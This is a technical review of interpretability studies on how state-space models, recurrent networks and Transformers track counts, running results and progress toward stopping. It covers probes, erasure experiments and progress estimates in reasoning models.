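This expression does not contain the copied symbols, so in a linear network the count affects the state in exactly the same way for every sequence. The output layer sums the contributions of all 64 planes, which mostly cancel during copying and align near the stopping time.

Suppose a network with two planes of rotation should write three symbols and then stop at step 3. The angle in the first plane starts at 315° and increases by 135° per step, and the angle in the second starts at 225° and increases by 45° per step. The end token's lead is −1 plus the cosines of the two angles.

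| Step | Plane 1 | Plane 2 | Sum | End token's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Neither plane grows or shrinks. The network stops at step 3 because both angles reach a full turn then. Turning the second plane by an extra 180° at the start changes the sums to 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and the network stops before writing anything. Turning both planes by 30° gives 0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.73, and the network still stops at the right step. Turning both by 90° gives 1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, and the network doesn't stop at the right step.

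With 64 planes, the planes' contributions align only partly at the stopping step. Dräger divided the length of the summed contributions by the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. This ratio would be about 1 for contributions in unrelated directions and 8 for 64 equal contributions in the same direction. The five trained SSMs had ratios between 2.6 and 3.6.

The trained SSMs responded to changes in phase much as the example does. The table gives the range across the five models. The first two rows show the results of rotating the part of the state that comes from the count, at one to eight steps before the end. The last three show the results of adding a vector to the state at the first output step to change the number of copies.

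| Change to the state | Stops at the intended step | Copied symbols correct |
|---|---|---|
| A different random angle for each plane | 1.5–4.7% | 99.9–100% |
| One random angle for all planes | 26.8–31.6% | 100% |
| A fitted direction | 91.1–97.6% | 99.8–100% |
| The average effect of the instruction | 54.8–72.4% | 95.0–99.1% |
| A random direction of the same length | 0–0.1% | 95.3–97.5% |

Rotating each plane by a separate angle leaves the size of every contribution unchanged, so the loss of correct stopping must come from the change in phases. Rotating all the planes by a common angle partly preserves correct stopping, which shows that the planes' angles matter both relative to one another and relative to the output layer.

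Starting from a run with three copies, adding the fitted direction once gives four copies and adding it twice gives five, while subtracting it once gives two and subtracting it twice gives one. Dräger fitted the direction on examples with one, two and five copies. It also produced four copies, which were not in the fit, correctly in every test sequence of every model. One and five copies are outside the range that the networks trained on, but the fit included both, so these results show that the state can hold those counts, not that the networks had learned them. The direction failed at six copies, and in one of the five models it missed the success criteria that Dräger had set in advance.

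### Who can read the signal

Adding the direction at the first output step can change what the network does 40 steps later. The timing information is therefore present and has a causal effect from the start, even though the end token ranks below other tokens until the last step. The output layer also reads the state linearly, but its weights pick up the count only when the count matters for the next token.

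A linear probe can track the approach of the end much better than the output layer can. In the two-plane example, the probe could use the second plane's cosine alone, which rises at every step (−0.71, 0, 0.71, 1), while the sum that reaches the output layer stays at zero until step 3.

A badly chosen probe can also miss information that the state fully contains. If the direction $\xi$ encodes the count at the first output step, $A^u \xi$ encodes it $u$ steps later. The encoding rotates with the state, so a probe fitted at one step can point the wrong way a few steps later. Knowing the step number and $A$ is enough to undo the rotation exactly. Dräger fitted the readout of remaining steps only to the nonlinear networks, so it is unclear how well a single linear probe would work on the SSM.

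The size of the signal is no better as a general guide. During the last copy, the difference between two runs grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the nonlinear networks and shrank to 61–65% of its initial size in the SSMs, yet both kinds stopped on time. A summary statistic such as the entropy that Noon used could therefore move in opposite directions in two networks that time their stopping equally well.

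Some recurrent networks store information in a form that no linear probe can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of nonlinear recurrent network, to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in their state, encoded each position's token by magnitude instead of direction. These encodings overlap in every direction, so no linear subspace holds just one token. Larger networks stored each position's token in a separate subspace.

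Transformers, too, can output the wrong count when a probe can recover the right one from their activations. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small Llama and Qwen models how often a word occurs in a list of repeated words. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when the right number was 10, yet a linear probe recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. A feed-forward block near the end of the network produced the wrong answer, and switching that block off changed the answer. The probe result is based on only 13 prompts, in which the count and the length of the list rise together, so the probe may have detected the length instead of the count.

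### What the copying task leaves out

The task is much simpler than reasoning because the instruction gives the count explicitly and no sampled token changes how much work remains. The sequence also always has eight symbols, so the experiment cannot distinguish a single countdown of steps from a pair of counters, one for copies and one for position within a copy.

The SSM in the study applies the same matrix at every step, so it is not selective. The numbers in Mamba's state can decay but not rotate, so a Mamba layer would need another way to time its stopping, perhaps a balance between numbers that decay at different speeds. No one has tested whether Mamba-3, which can rotate its state, learns this kind of phase code. The study also does not compare the SSM with a Transformer.

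### End tokens and longer sequences

Learning when to stop can make a network's state depend on the lengths it trained on. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same data, one with an end token and one without. In testing, they let both networks write past the correct length and cut each output at the best point, so the comparison measured only what the networks wrote.

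Newman and colleagues first trained LSTMs, another type of gated recurrent network, to close nested brackets. Some were trained with an end token and some without, and both kinds were perfect at the training lengths. On sequences about ten times longer, the networks trained with an end token scored 60% to 68%, and those trained without one scored 86% to 98%. In the networks trained with an end token, the states formed long, thin clusters, which the paper calls "length manifolds". All the states in a cluster had the same open brackets, and the state drifted from one end of the cluster to the other as the sequence went on. On longer sequences, the states collected at the tips of the clusters or left them. The clusters track position in the sequence, although they resemble a progress signal.

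The second task was to translate short commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. The LSTM's state became stuck once the end token had the highest score, and it stayed stuck even when the network was prevented from stopping. The Transformers often had the right content but stopped at the wrong point. In ten of eleven tests, those trained with an end token got at most 9% of the longer commands right when no output length was imposed. Forcing the correct length raised this to between 51% and 100%. In German-to-English translation, leaving out the end token made no consistent difference, possibly because ordinary text contains many other cues to length.

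A bracket sequence can end whenever no bracket is open. A linear classifier also identified these points more accurately from the states of networks trained without an end token, with 92% to 100% accuracy on the longer sequences, compared with 90% to 97% for the other networks. So the signal for whether any bracket was open generalized to new lengths slightly better when training had not rewarded the network for tracking position.

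### Whether Transformers carry a count forward

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compares recurrent networks and Transformers on a similar task. The model reads 1 to 20 items and a trigger, then writes one response token per item and an end token. The model can solve this by counting up while reading and down while writing, and stopping at zero. During writing, the count is the number of response tokens left.

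To test for such a count, the researchers learned a rotation of the model's internal vector that puts the supposed count in a few coordinates, then swapped those coordinates between two runs. If a run with five responses left receives a count of two, it should write two more and stop. The swap gave the predicted output in 94.6% of cases for GRUs and 99.3% for LSTMs. Choosing units by their correlation with the count worked much less well. In one small LSTM, two units followed the count closely, but swapping only those two gave the predicted output in 39.9% of cases.

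The same swap in two-layer Transformers worked in only 11% to 13% of cases. These models better fit a program that gives each item a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, and adds up all the values again at every step. Swapping these values had the predicted effect in 88% of cases in models without position encodings and 80% in models with them. The second figure rose to 93.5% in models trained with filler tokens, which prevented them from inferring the count from position. Grant and colleagues also replaced the latest token's entire vector after the first layer, and in 96.4% of cases the Transformer continued as it would have without the change. These Transformers recompute the count from the context instead of carrying it forward.

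Grant and colleagues also prove that a Transformer needs at least $t$ layers to hold a running state after $t$ steps. The proof assumes that each state can only be built from the one before. A Transformer can count without doing this, because a single attention layer can average over all the items, as the toy counter did. The theorem therefore rules out only updating a count step by step when there are more steps than layers. The evidence that Transformers recompute the count comes from the swaps.

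Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a released Transformer, computes a remaining amount in a way that resembles phase alignment. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model breaks lines in text with a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in about six dimensions, and the line width along a similar curve. In the residual stream the two representations are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the similarity approaches 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives an estimate of how many characters are left. Changing that estimate changed whether the model started a new line. The estimate concerns the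 end of a line, not the end of the answer, but it shows that a Transformer can compute what remains by comparing the amount used with a limit.

Larger Transformers may also carry a count across token positions. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters how many identical items a list contained. A linear probe could read the count at every depth they tested. Editing that readout at the last token almost never changed the answer, but shifting the count at all item positions from the middle layers onwards changed the answer in three of the six models.

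They then replaced the internal vectors of the last eight to twelve items with those from a list of a different length and let the model continue with further items. In the Transformer gpt-oss-20b, the answer followed the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases. In two other models it did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. The transplant would not have affected a model that recounted everything from the tokens, because the text had not changed. A deep Transformer can apparently spread a running total over several recent positions, so editing only the latest vector may have no effect even when the model uses the count.

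## Experiment: where five architectures hold a running result, layer by layer

A running total appears at a particular layer of a network as well as at a particular point in the text, because each layer can build only on the layers below it. Jiang compared where a running result becomes readable in five architectures: a Transformer, the SSMs Mamba and Mamba-2, and two nonlinear recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU. If carrying a fixed-size state made a calculation easier to follow, the result should be easier to read in the four recurrent networks than in the Transformer on every task.

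### Three tasks and their layer profiles

In each task, the network reads a string and reports a running result after every symbol. For parity, the string 1101 gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The permutation task tracks the order of three objects under two moves, a swap of the first two objects and a rotation that sends the first object to the end. Starting from ABC, a swap and then a rotation gives ACB, while a rotation and then a swap gives CBA. The six possible reorderings form the group $S_3$.

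The last task is bracket depth, the number of brackets still open. For example, the string ([]( has depths 1, 2, 1, 2. A depth of 3 means that at least three more brackets must follow, but there could be many more. So none of the tasks has a label for the number of steps remaining.

All the networks have four layers, and the Transformer and the two SSMs have about 830,000 parameters each. Jiang trained each network four times on strings of 40 symbols, then fitted a linear probe to the residual stream after each layer. Guessing is right half the time on parity, a sixth of the time on permutations and an eleventh of the time on bracket depth. The table therefore rescales probe accuracy so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

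| Architecture | Parity, layers 1–4 | Permutations, layers 1–4 | Bracket depth, layers 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11, 0.39, 0.66, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.46, 0.91 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0.11, 0.21, 0.45, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.30, 0.56, 1.00 | 0.81, 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.28, 0.44, 0.95 | 0.83, 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 1.00 | 0.14, 0.19, 0.26, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00 |
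| GRU | 0.43, 0.52, 0.82, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.84, 1.00 | 0.94, 1.00 |

How the result builds up across layers depends on the task as well as the architecture. On parity, it becomes fully readable in Mamba only at the last layer, while it builds up more gradually in the Transformer. On bracket depth, the result is already almost perfectly readable at the Transformer's first layer, while Mamba needs a second layer.

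The Transformer has a head start on brackets because all four attention heads in its first layer spread their weight almost evenly over the string, with a slight preference for recent symbols. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the average over ([]( is 0.5, and multiplying by the four symbols gives the depth, 2. An average is much less useful for parity, because an extra 1 always flips the answer while hardly changing the average.

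The parity contrast is weaker than it looks from the averages. The Transformer's four runs scored between 0.27 and 0.95 at the third layer, so some built up the result late, as Mamba did. On permutations, which also require updating a result at every symbol, Mamba's third layer scored slightly higher than the Transformer's. The GRU's early start on parity comes from a single run that had the answer from the first layer onwards.

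Mamba's parity scores roughly double at each layer. This doubling would occur if each layer merged neighbouring stretches of the string, as in the parallel scan, so that successive layers covered about 4, 8, 18 and 40 symbols. The scores are averaged over positions, so they cannot confirm this, but other studies have looked for such merging directly in Transformers.

### Several profiles from one architecture

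In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Transformers to report the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. The number of positions with a readable result grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from pairwise merging. If the models had worked from left to right, one move per layer, it would have grown by the same amount at each layer.

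With pairwise merging, the vector at the eighth move holds the combined effect of moves 7 and 8 after one layer, of moves 5 to 8 after two layers, and of all eight after three. The arrangement after the first four moves never appears in that vector. Probing for it there would give no sign that the calculation was half done, even though the model was working normally. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of their models.

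Some of the models took a shortcut by first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then using merging to settle the rest. A probe could read the odd-or-even part from fairly early layers in these models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the others. The order of the training data was enough to determine which method a model learned, so two copies of one architecture can have different profiles on the same task.

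A Transformer can also end up tracking only whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer Transformers to report running products of permutations and similar operations. With three objects, three of the six orders need an odd number of swaps and three need an even number. After the first several moves, the Transformers identified the right group of three and guessed within it, so they named the right order about 33.3% of the time. On a related task with 12 arrangements, a model found the right group of four in 99.96% of cases and the exact arrangement in 24.98%. Linear probes inside the models could likewise recover the group, but their accuracy within it was near chance.

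Several Mamba-2 models stopped at the same point, so stopping there is not unique to attention. This result also means that above-chance accuracy can be misleading, because a probe that finds the right order a third of the time, twice the rate of guessing, may be decoding one fact perfectly and nothing else.

Sharing weights between layers can change the profile more than anything in Jiang's table. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave Transformers the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, the node four steps from 3 is 9, reached through 11, 6 and 2. Training never rewarded the models for those intermediate nodes.

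One model ran a block of four layers eight times, and another had 32 separate layers. In the looped model, the intermediate nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the model with separate layers, nothing beyond the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

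Both models solved the task, but a progress display based on these probes would work only for the looped one. For the other, it would show no progress through more than three-quarters of the layers and then jump to the end. When Sesodia and colleagues added a prediction loss at layers 8, 16 and 24, the nodes also became readable one by one in a model with separate layers, though only two of five such models learned the task. They also replaced the looped model's internal vectors partway through with those from a run that started at a different node. This affected the answer, which showed that the model uses these intermediate results.

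When a Transformer writes out its working, it again tends to hold the running result in late layers. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trace state tracking mainly to late-layer feed-forward neurons and report that the sets of active neurons identify each state with nearly 100% accuracy.

### Larger models and new tasks

Jiang repeated the comparison on small released models, fine-tuning Mamba-130M (24 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers) on the same tasks, and the pattern held. On parity, the result became readable late in Mamba and gradually in Pythia. On bracket depth, it became readable gradually in Mamba and within the first few layers in Pythia.

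The order was the same for nesting depth in real Python code. Pythia came within one point of its best probe accuracy 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba did so at 83%. But the probes already scored 86% and 82% at the input layer because most code is only shallowly nested, so very little of the final accuracy can come from tracking the brackets.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that every probe needs a floor of this kind, meaning the accuracy achievable without the computation in question. One of its examples is a Transformer trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74.5% of the time, which is worse than predicting from where players placed discs and ignoring every flip. A probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move was right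 98.6% of the time, which closed 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Only the second result is evidence that the model tracks the flips. For a progress probe, the obvious floor is the position baseline.

Jiang first attributed the reversal to the kind of result being tracked. In parity and permutations, each new symbol updates one running value, while bracket depth and similar tasks describe a stack of open items. Some controlled evidence supported this explanation. In Mamba models that were almost perfect at two tasks with two possible answers each, the average score across layers was 0.33 for a running remainder and 0.69 for the type of the most recently opened bracket.

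The explanation then failed on new tasks. Before training, Jiang predicted the average score for three of them, counting a prediction as successful only if it held for both the Transformer and Mamba. None of the three predictions succeeded. The worst miss was on addition with carries, where Jiang predicted scores below 0.50 but got 0.94 for the Transformer and nearly 1.00 for Mamba. A probe given only the digits in the current column was right 88% of the time, which means much of this task needed no running result.

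The first version of the paper presented the reversal as its main finding. The current version, *Refit the Probe*, keeps it as an observation about these tasks and drops the general explanation. That seems right, since the well-supported part of the reversal is a difference of about one layer on bracket depth.

In a related experiment on the same bracket strings, Jiang trained some small networks to report the depth and others to report the type of the most recently opened bracket, which could be one of two. In the networks trained on type, a probe for the type reached 96% accuracy at the third layer of the Transformer and 80% in Mamba. In the networks trained on depth, its accuracy stayed between 50% and 56%, close to guessing. So a probe could read a quantity from these networks when they were trained to report it, and largely could not otherwise. Most language models are not trained to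 report how many steps remain.

At 1.4 billion parameters, by contrast, Pythia and Mamba both scored between 84% and 87% on the unrewarded quantity when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy. Architecture had seemed to matter in an initial comparison, where a run of Pythia scored near chance and a run of Mamba scored 81%, but those runs had reached different levels of accuracy on the task. Any comparison of a Transformer with an SSM needs to match task accuracy, because one model may have learned more than the other.

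In small networks that mixed attention and SSM layers, how readable the running result was at the third of four layers depended strongly on whether the top layer was attention or an SSM. This pattern held in new training runs but failed in six-layer networks, so it can't be used to decide where to place a probe in a large hybrid.

### A deleted direction leaves the result in place

On parity, deleting the probe's direction caused a loss of 32% in the small Transformer and 19% in Mamba, while deleting random directions with a similar amount of variation had almost no effect. This is usually interpreted to mean that the deletion removed information both networks needed.

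They had not lost it. When Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors, it recovered the original accuracy in every case, even after the deletion of every direction the first probe had used. In the earlier example, $h = (y, y)$, the probe read only one of two copies, but the same thing can happen when it reads both. Let $y$ be 1 or −1, and add some noise to each copy:

$$h = (y + a,\; y + b)$$

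If $a$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $b$ one of 0.2, the best linear probe gives the cleaner copy four times as much weight, so its direction is (4, 1). After that direction is gone, all that remains is the component along (1, −4):

$$(y + a) - 4(y + b) = -3y + a - 4b$$

A new probe can read $y$ from this with 99.99% accuracy. A later layer that still combines the copies in the ratio 4 to 1 gets exactly zero and fails, while a layer that reads along (1, −4) is unaffected. The loss in performance therefore measures how closely the network's readout matches the probe's.

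*Null It Out* (2020) pointed out that a newly trained classifier can often recover a property after one deletion, and introduced the iterative procedure that Jiang uses for erasure. In the example, the second round deletes (1, −4), which leaves nothing.

With a better choice of direction, one round would have been enough. The average vector is (1, 1) when $y$ is 1 and (−1, −1) when it is −1. Deleting the component along the line between these averages leaves $(y + a) - (y + b) = a - b$, which does not depend on $y$. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) applied this method to gender information in word vectors, and a single deletion worked about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative procedure. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many copies a network keeps. Jiang found that wider models needed many more deletions and concluded that they store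 the result more redundantly, but the procedure may account for some of those deletions.

### What erasure adds

Jiang reports the loss from erasure as a share of the accuracy above chance. If accuracy on parity falls from 100% to 52%, the loss is 96%. The table gives the loss for each model, followed in brackets by the loss from deleting the same number of random directions.

| Model | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
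|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 94.5% (0.1%) | 96.8% (3.9%) | 93.2% (58.6%) |
| Mamba, 4 layers | 46.4% (0.0%) | 97.4% (1.0%) | 69.9% (30.7%) |
| Mamba-2, 4 layers | 97.2% (0.0%) | 98.1% (2.1%) | 85.0% (35.4%) |
| Pythia-160M | 71.3% (2.4%) | – | 91.8% (41.8%) |
| Mamba-130M | 88.6% (1.3%) | – | 71.3% (10.3%) |

The small networks, including the LSTM and GRU, were tested on parity and permutations, giving ten combinations of network and task. In nine of them, erasure caused a loss of between 78% and 98%. The exception was Mamba on parity, where the loss was 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points across four runs. Jiang does not treat this as a property of Mamba, because Pythia-160M varied almost as much on the same task.

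These large losses are weaker evidence than they seem. On parity and permutations, the small networks' running results became fully readable only at the last layer, so Jiang erased them there. Only a normalisation and a linear output map follow that layer, and a linear map can hardly recover what no linear probe can. Successful erasure therefore almost guaranteed a loss near 100%. Mamba's 46% may mean that the erasure was incomplete in some runs.

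Bracket depth is a better test because it becomes readable early, when later layers still have computation to do. But erasing it removed most of the layer's width, and random deletions of that size also did serious damage. Another comparison at the Transformer's first layer, which apparently deleted fewer directions, is more convincing. Deleting the directions that carried the depth reduced performance by 87.8%, compared with 1.0% for random directions.

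In the pretrained models, the erasure was partial. Jiang stopped after deleting 256 of the 768 directions, and by then probes had fallen to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, new probes were still right 54% of the time in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. The losses on parity are far above those in the random controls, so the deleted directions clearly mattered, but the figures do not show how the models would do with the running result fully removed.

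Erasure is more informative when the erased quantity differs from the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased grammatical properties from the final vectors of BERT, a Transformer that predicts words from their context, and measured the effect on its predictions. Probes identified detailed parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and erasing them reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while random deletions reduced it to 56.5%. Probes were also 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, but erasing this information left word accuracy at 94.2%. The model's last step used the parts of speech but not the phrase boundaries, although both were easy to read from the vectors.

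The number of remaining steps is like these grammatical properties in that a language model does not normally output it. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained the layers after the erasure. For parts of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7%, which suggests that the erasure had removed little else of importance. An experimenter who erased a progress signal could do the same with the true number of remaining steps.

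### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at every layer of the fine-tuned models to see where deleting it did the most harm. For bracket depth, the most harmful layer to delete it from was different from the layer where the probe was most accurate. The layer numbers below start from 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
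|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The largest losses varied by about 20 points between runs, so the exact layers are uncertain. Even so, over Mamba's last four layers, the probe became more accurate while the damage from deleting its direction almost disappeared. In the first version of the paper, Jiang reported almost no damage at Mamba's most readable layer on any task, and took this to mean that the model spreads the result over many directions. In that version, Jiang had fitted the probe to one vector and deleted the direction from another.

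These figures have the weakness that Jiang found in all single-direction deletions. Mamba computes its answer from the output of layer 23, its last, so the depth must be there and the model must use it. A loss of 0.7% at that layer can only mean that the output map reads the depth from other directions. The table shows where the probe's own direction matters, but the model could depend most on the depth at other layers. The best layer for displaying a progress signal could therefore be a poor place to edit it.

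The choice of the most readable layer is sometimes arbitrary. On bracket depth, the small networks reached a perfect probe score at two to four consecutive layers, so random differences between runs decided which one counted as best. In Mamba, deletion lowered performance by 12% to 14% in the two runs where the chosen layer was the third, and had no effect in the two where it was the fourth. Jiang now uses the earliest layer that scores within half a point of the best.

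Replacing a vector avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on a probe. Jiang took Mamba-130M's layer 22 residual vector from a run on one string and inserted it at one position in a run on another. On average, this moved the score of the donor string's answer 97.5% of the way to its value in the donor run on parity, and 98.4% on bracket depth. That vector is nearly enough to determine the current answer. But only one layer runs after the swap, so the result is weak evidence about how the model carries the answer to the next symbol.

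### Inside the recurrent state

All of Jiang's probes read the residual stream, but Mamba carries its running result from one symbol to the next in the recurrent state. Even if parity becomes readable only at the last layer of the stream, an earlier layer's state might already contain it. This is plausible because Wang and Reid recovered intermediate concepts better from the state than from the stream on five of six kinds of task in the original Mamba and on all six in Mamba-2. Parity's late appearance in the stream therefore doesn't establish when Mamba's state first holds the result.

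Zhang and Li studied the recurrent state of LSTMs and GRUs learning to track five objects. Partway through training, the networks could locate two of the objects but could not tell how the other three were arranged. Zhang and Li copied a few directions of the state from one run into another, then let the second run continue with its own moves. Over the next 50 moves, between 90.0% and 99.9% of predictions matched where those moves would have put the first run's two objects. Copying three directions was enough in four of the six networks, and the other two needed seven. When Zhang and Li copied everything except those directions, the second run kept its original objects.

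So a small part of a recurrent state can hold a running result that the network goes on using. The experiment covered only nonlinear networks. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a linear recurrence of the kind used in SSMs cannot both preserve the differences between possible results and correct errors along those differences. Small errors therefore accumulate until the states for different results overlap. In trained models, the point at which the states overlapped predicted the sequence length at which accuracy collapsed.

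Jiang's results fit this account. On strings of 120 symbols, three times the training length, the LSTM stayed perfect on parity and permutations, while Mamba was 77% accurate on parity and 48% on permutations. The Transformer scored lower, at 67% and 42%, although it has no recurrent state in which errors could build up. An SSM may therefore carry a running result further than a Transformer of the same size.

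## Observation: progress signals in released reasoning Transformers

Parity and bracket depth have a correct value after every symbol, so an experimenter can check a probe at each step. When a released model works on a mathematics problem, there is no known correct value for its progress at each step, but an experimenter can count its tokens once it stops. Several groups have used these counts to test whether a Transformer's internal vectors predict how far through its reasoning it is. Their results are relevant to Noon's claim that Transformers signal completion only by responding to surface cues.

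### Sorting tokens into ten bins

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues ran three Transformers on about 25,000 mathematics problems and kept one reasoning trace per problem. They fitted their ten-bin probes at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model. The middle-layer probes were the most accurate on ordinary traces in all three models.

| Model | Traces up to 16,000 tokens | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
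| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

Random guessing among the ten bins would be correct 10% of the time. The Qwen3-4B probe missed by 1.1 bins on average, or about 11 percentage points of progress, whereas always choosing a middle bin would miss by 2.5. On long traces, the DeepScaleR probe missed by almost three bins, which is worse than always choosing a middle bin.

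The paper cautions that these results may partly reflect token position and expected length, because the labels are positions divided by lengths. A probe can certainly access position. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, found that from layer 2 onwards, models encode the length of the text so far.

A more direct test compares the probes with position baselines, which are simple rules based on the mean or median trace length, on three other sets of mathematics problems. On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe was off by 15.7 points for DeepScaleR and 19.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, while the best baseline was off by 18.5 and 23.7.

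The comparison makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. Each figure comes from the best of six probes, and the rule of dividing position by a typical length is not the best way to predict progress from position. Suppose half the traces run to 2,000 tokens and half to 14,000. The mean is 8,000, so at token 4,000 the rule gives 0.5. But every short trace has ended by then, and the correct value for the rest is 4,000 / 14,000, or 0.29. A probe that learned only this pattern would beat the rule with no information about the particular problem.

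On longer traces, the best probe missed by 13.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 15.0 for Qwen3-0.6B, far less than any length rule. The length rules are easy to beat here because they give 100% from the moment a trace passes the typical length. But a constant guess of 50% would miss by about 25 points, so the two Qwen probes' predictions did contain some information about progress. The DeepScaleR probe missed by 32.0 points, which is worse than the constant guess. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 to 40 long traces per model.

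### Models that write their own estimates

The same group trained the three models to write their progress as a percentage after each segment of their reasoning. The training text was mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, with the true percentage inserted at each break. Since the breaks come at fairly regular intervals, a model could learn to extrapolate from its earlier reports. To discourage this, the researchers hid a growing share of those reports, up to half, in one version of the training.

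Qwen3-4B trained in this way did best, with a mean error of 0.161 on new mathematics problems. Estimating progress by dividing the current position by the mean length for each dataset gave an error of 0.238. On a sample of 50 traces, the model's error was 0.167 when the researchers removed all its earlier reports and 0.175 when they left them in, so it wasn't simply extrapolating from those reports.

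The evidence from the other models is weaker. Only one other of the six trained models, a DeepScaleR model, beat the mean-length rule. Its error was 0.218, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.295 for what appears to be the same model.

On the logic and spatial puzzles, the length rules had the lowest error every time. Qwen3-4B's error was 0.157, about as low as on mathematics, but dividing by the median length for each type of puzzle gave 0.061. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median rule had an error of about 0.01, which means that nearly all its traces on a given type of puzzle had the same length. The trained models solved at most 1.8% of these puzzles, and many traces may have continued until they reached a length limit.

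Even the good result on mathematics shows only that a Transformer can learn to estimate its progress. Training could have created the estimate, much as bracket type was readable in Jiang's small networks mainly when the task required them to output it. The probes on unmodified models are more relevant to what Transformers represent by default.

### How much of the error is chance

A perfect indicator would still make errors on these tests, because the label depends on which continuation the model samples. If a model at token 1,000 is equally likely to write 500 or 3,000 more tokens, the label is either 67% or 25%, while progress as defined is 1,000 / 2,750, or 36%. An indicator that reports 36% misses one label by 30 points and the other by 11, for an average error of 21 points. Any other answer between 25% and 67% has the same average error, and an answer outside that range does worse, so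 21 points is the lowest average error any indicator can achieve here.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this spread by taking 500 traces from each original model, cutting each trace at six points and sampling eight continuations from every cut. The progress values differed from their average by 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR and 0.027 for Qwen3-4B.

The spread for Qwen3-4B is about a sixth of the error in its written estimates. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the written estimates came from a retrained model and included harder competition problems. But most of the error probably comes from the estimates themselves. The text so far, and therefore the KV cache, seems to determine the remaining length much more precisely than any of these methods can estimate it.

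### Remaining tokens against a countdown

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of remaining tokens instead of the fraction done. They studied three Transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. One linear probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted the total length of the answer. Another read each token of the answer and predicted how many were left.

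The main baseline is stricter than predicting a typical length. It takes the first probe's estimate and subtracts one for every token written. If the estimate is 200 tokens, the baseline predicts 150 remaining after 50 tokens, whatever the model has written. To beat it, the second probe must use information that arises during the answer.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, always predicting the median missed by 70 tokens, the countdown by 44 and the second probe by 37. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. The countdown has the weakness of staying at zero once an answer runs longer than estimated. A rule that used position better might match the probe in some of those 13 cases.

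Chance limits these predictions too. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each GSM8K problem, the length of a typical answer differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. The prompt probe was off by 42 tokens, fairly close to that limit. A regression on the question's length and vocabulary was off by 50.5 tokens, and always predicting the median length was off by 58.7. These two surface features were therefore enough to get about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

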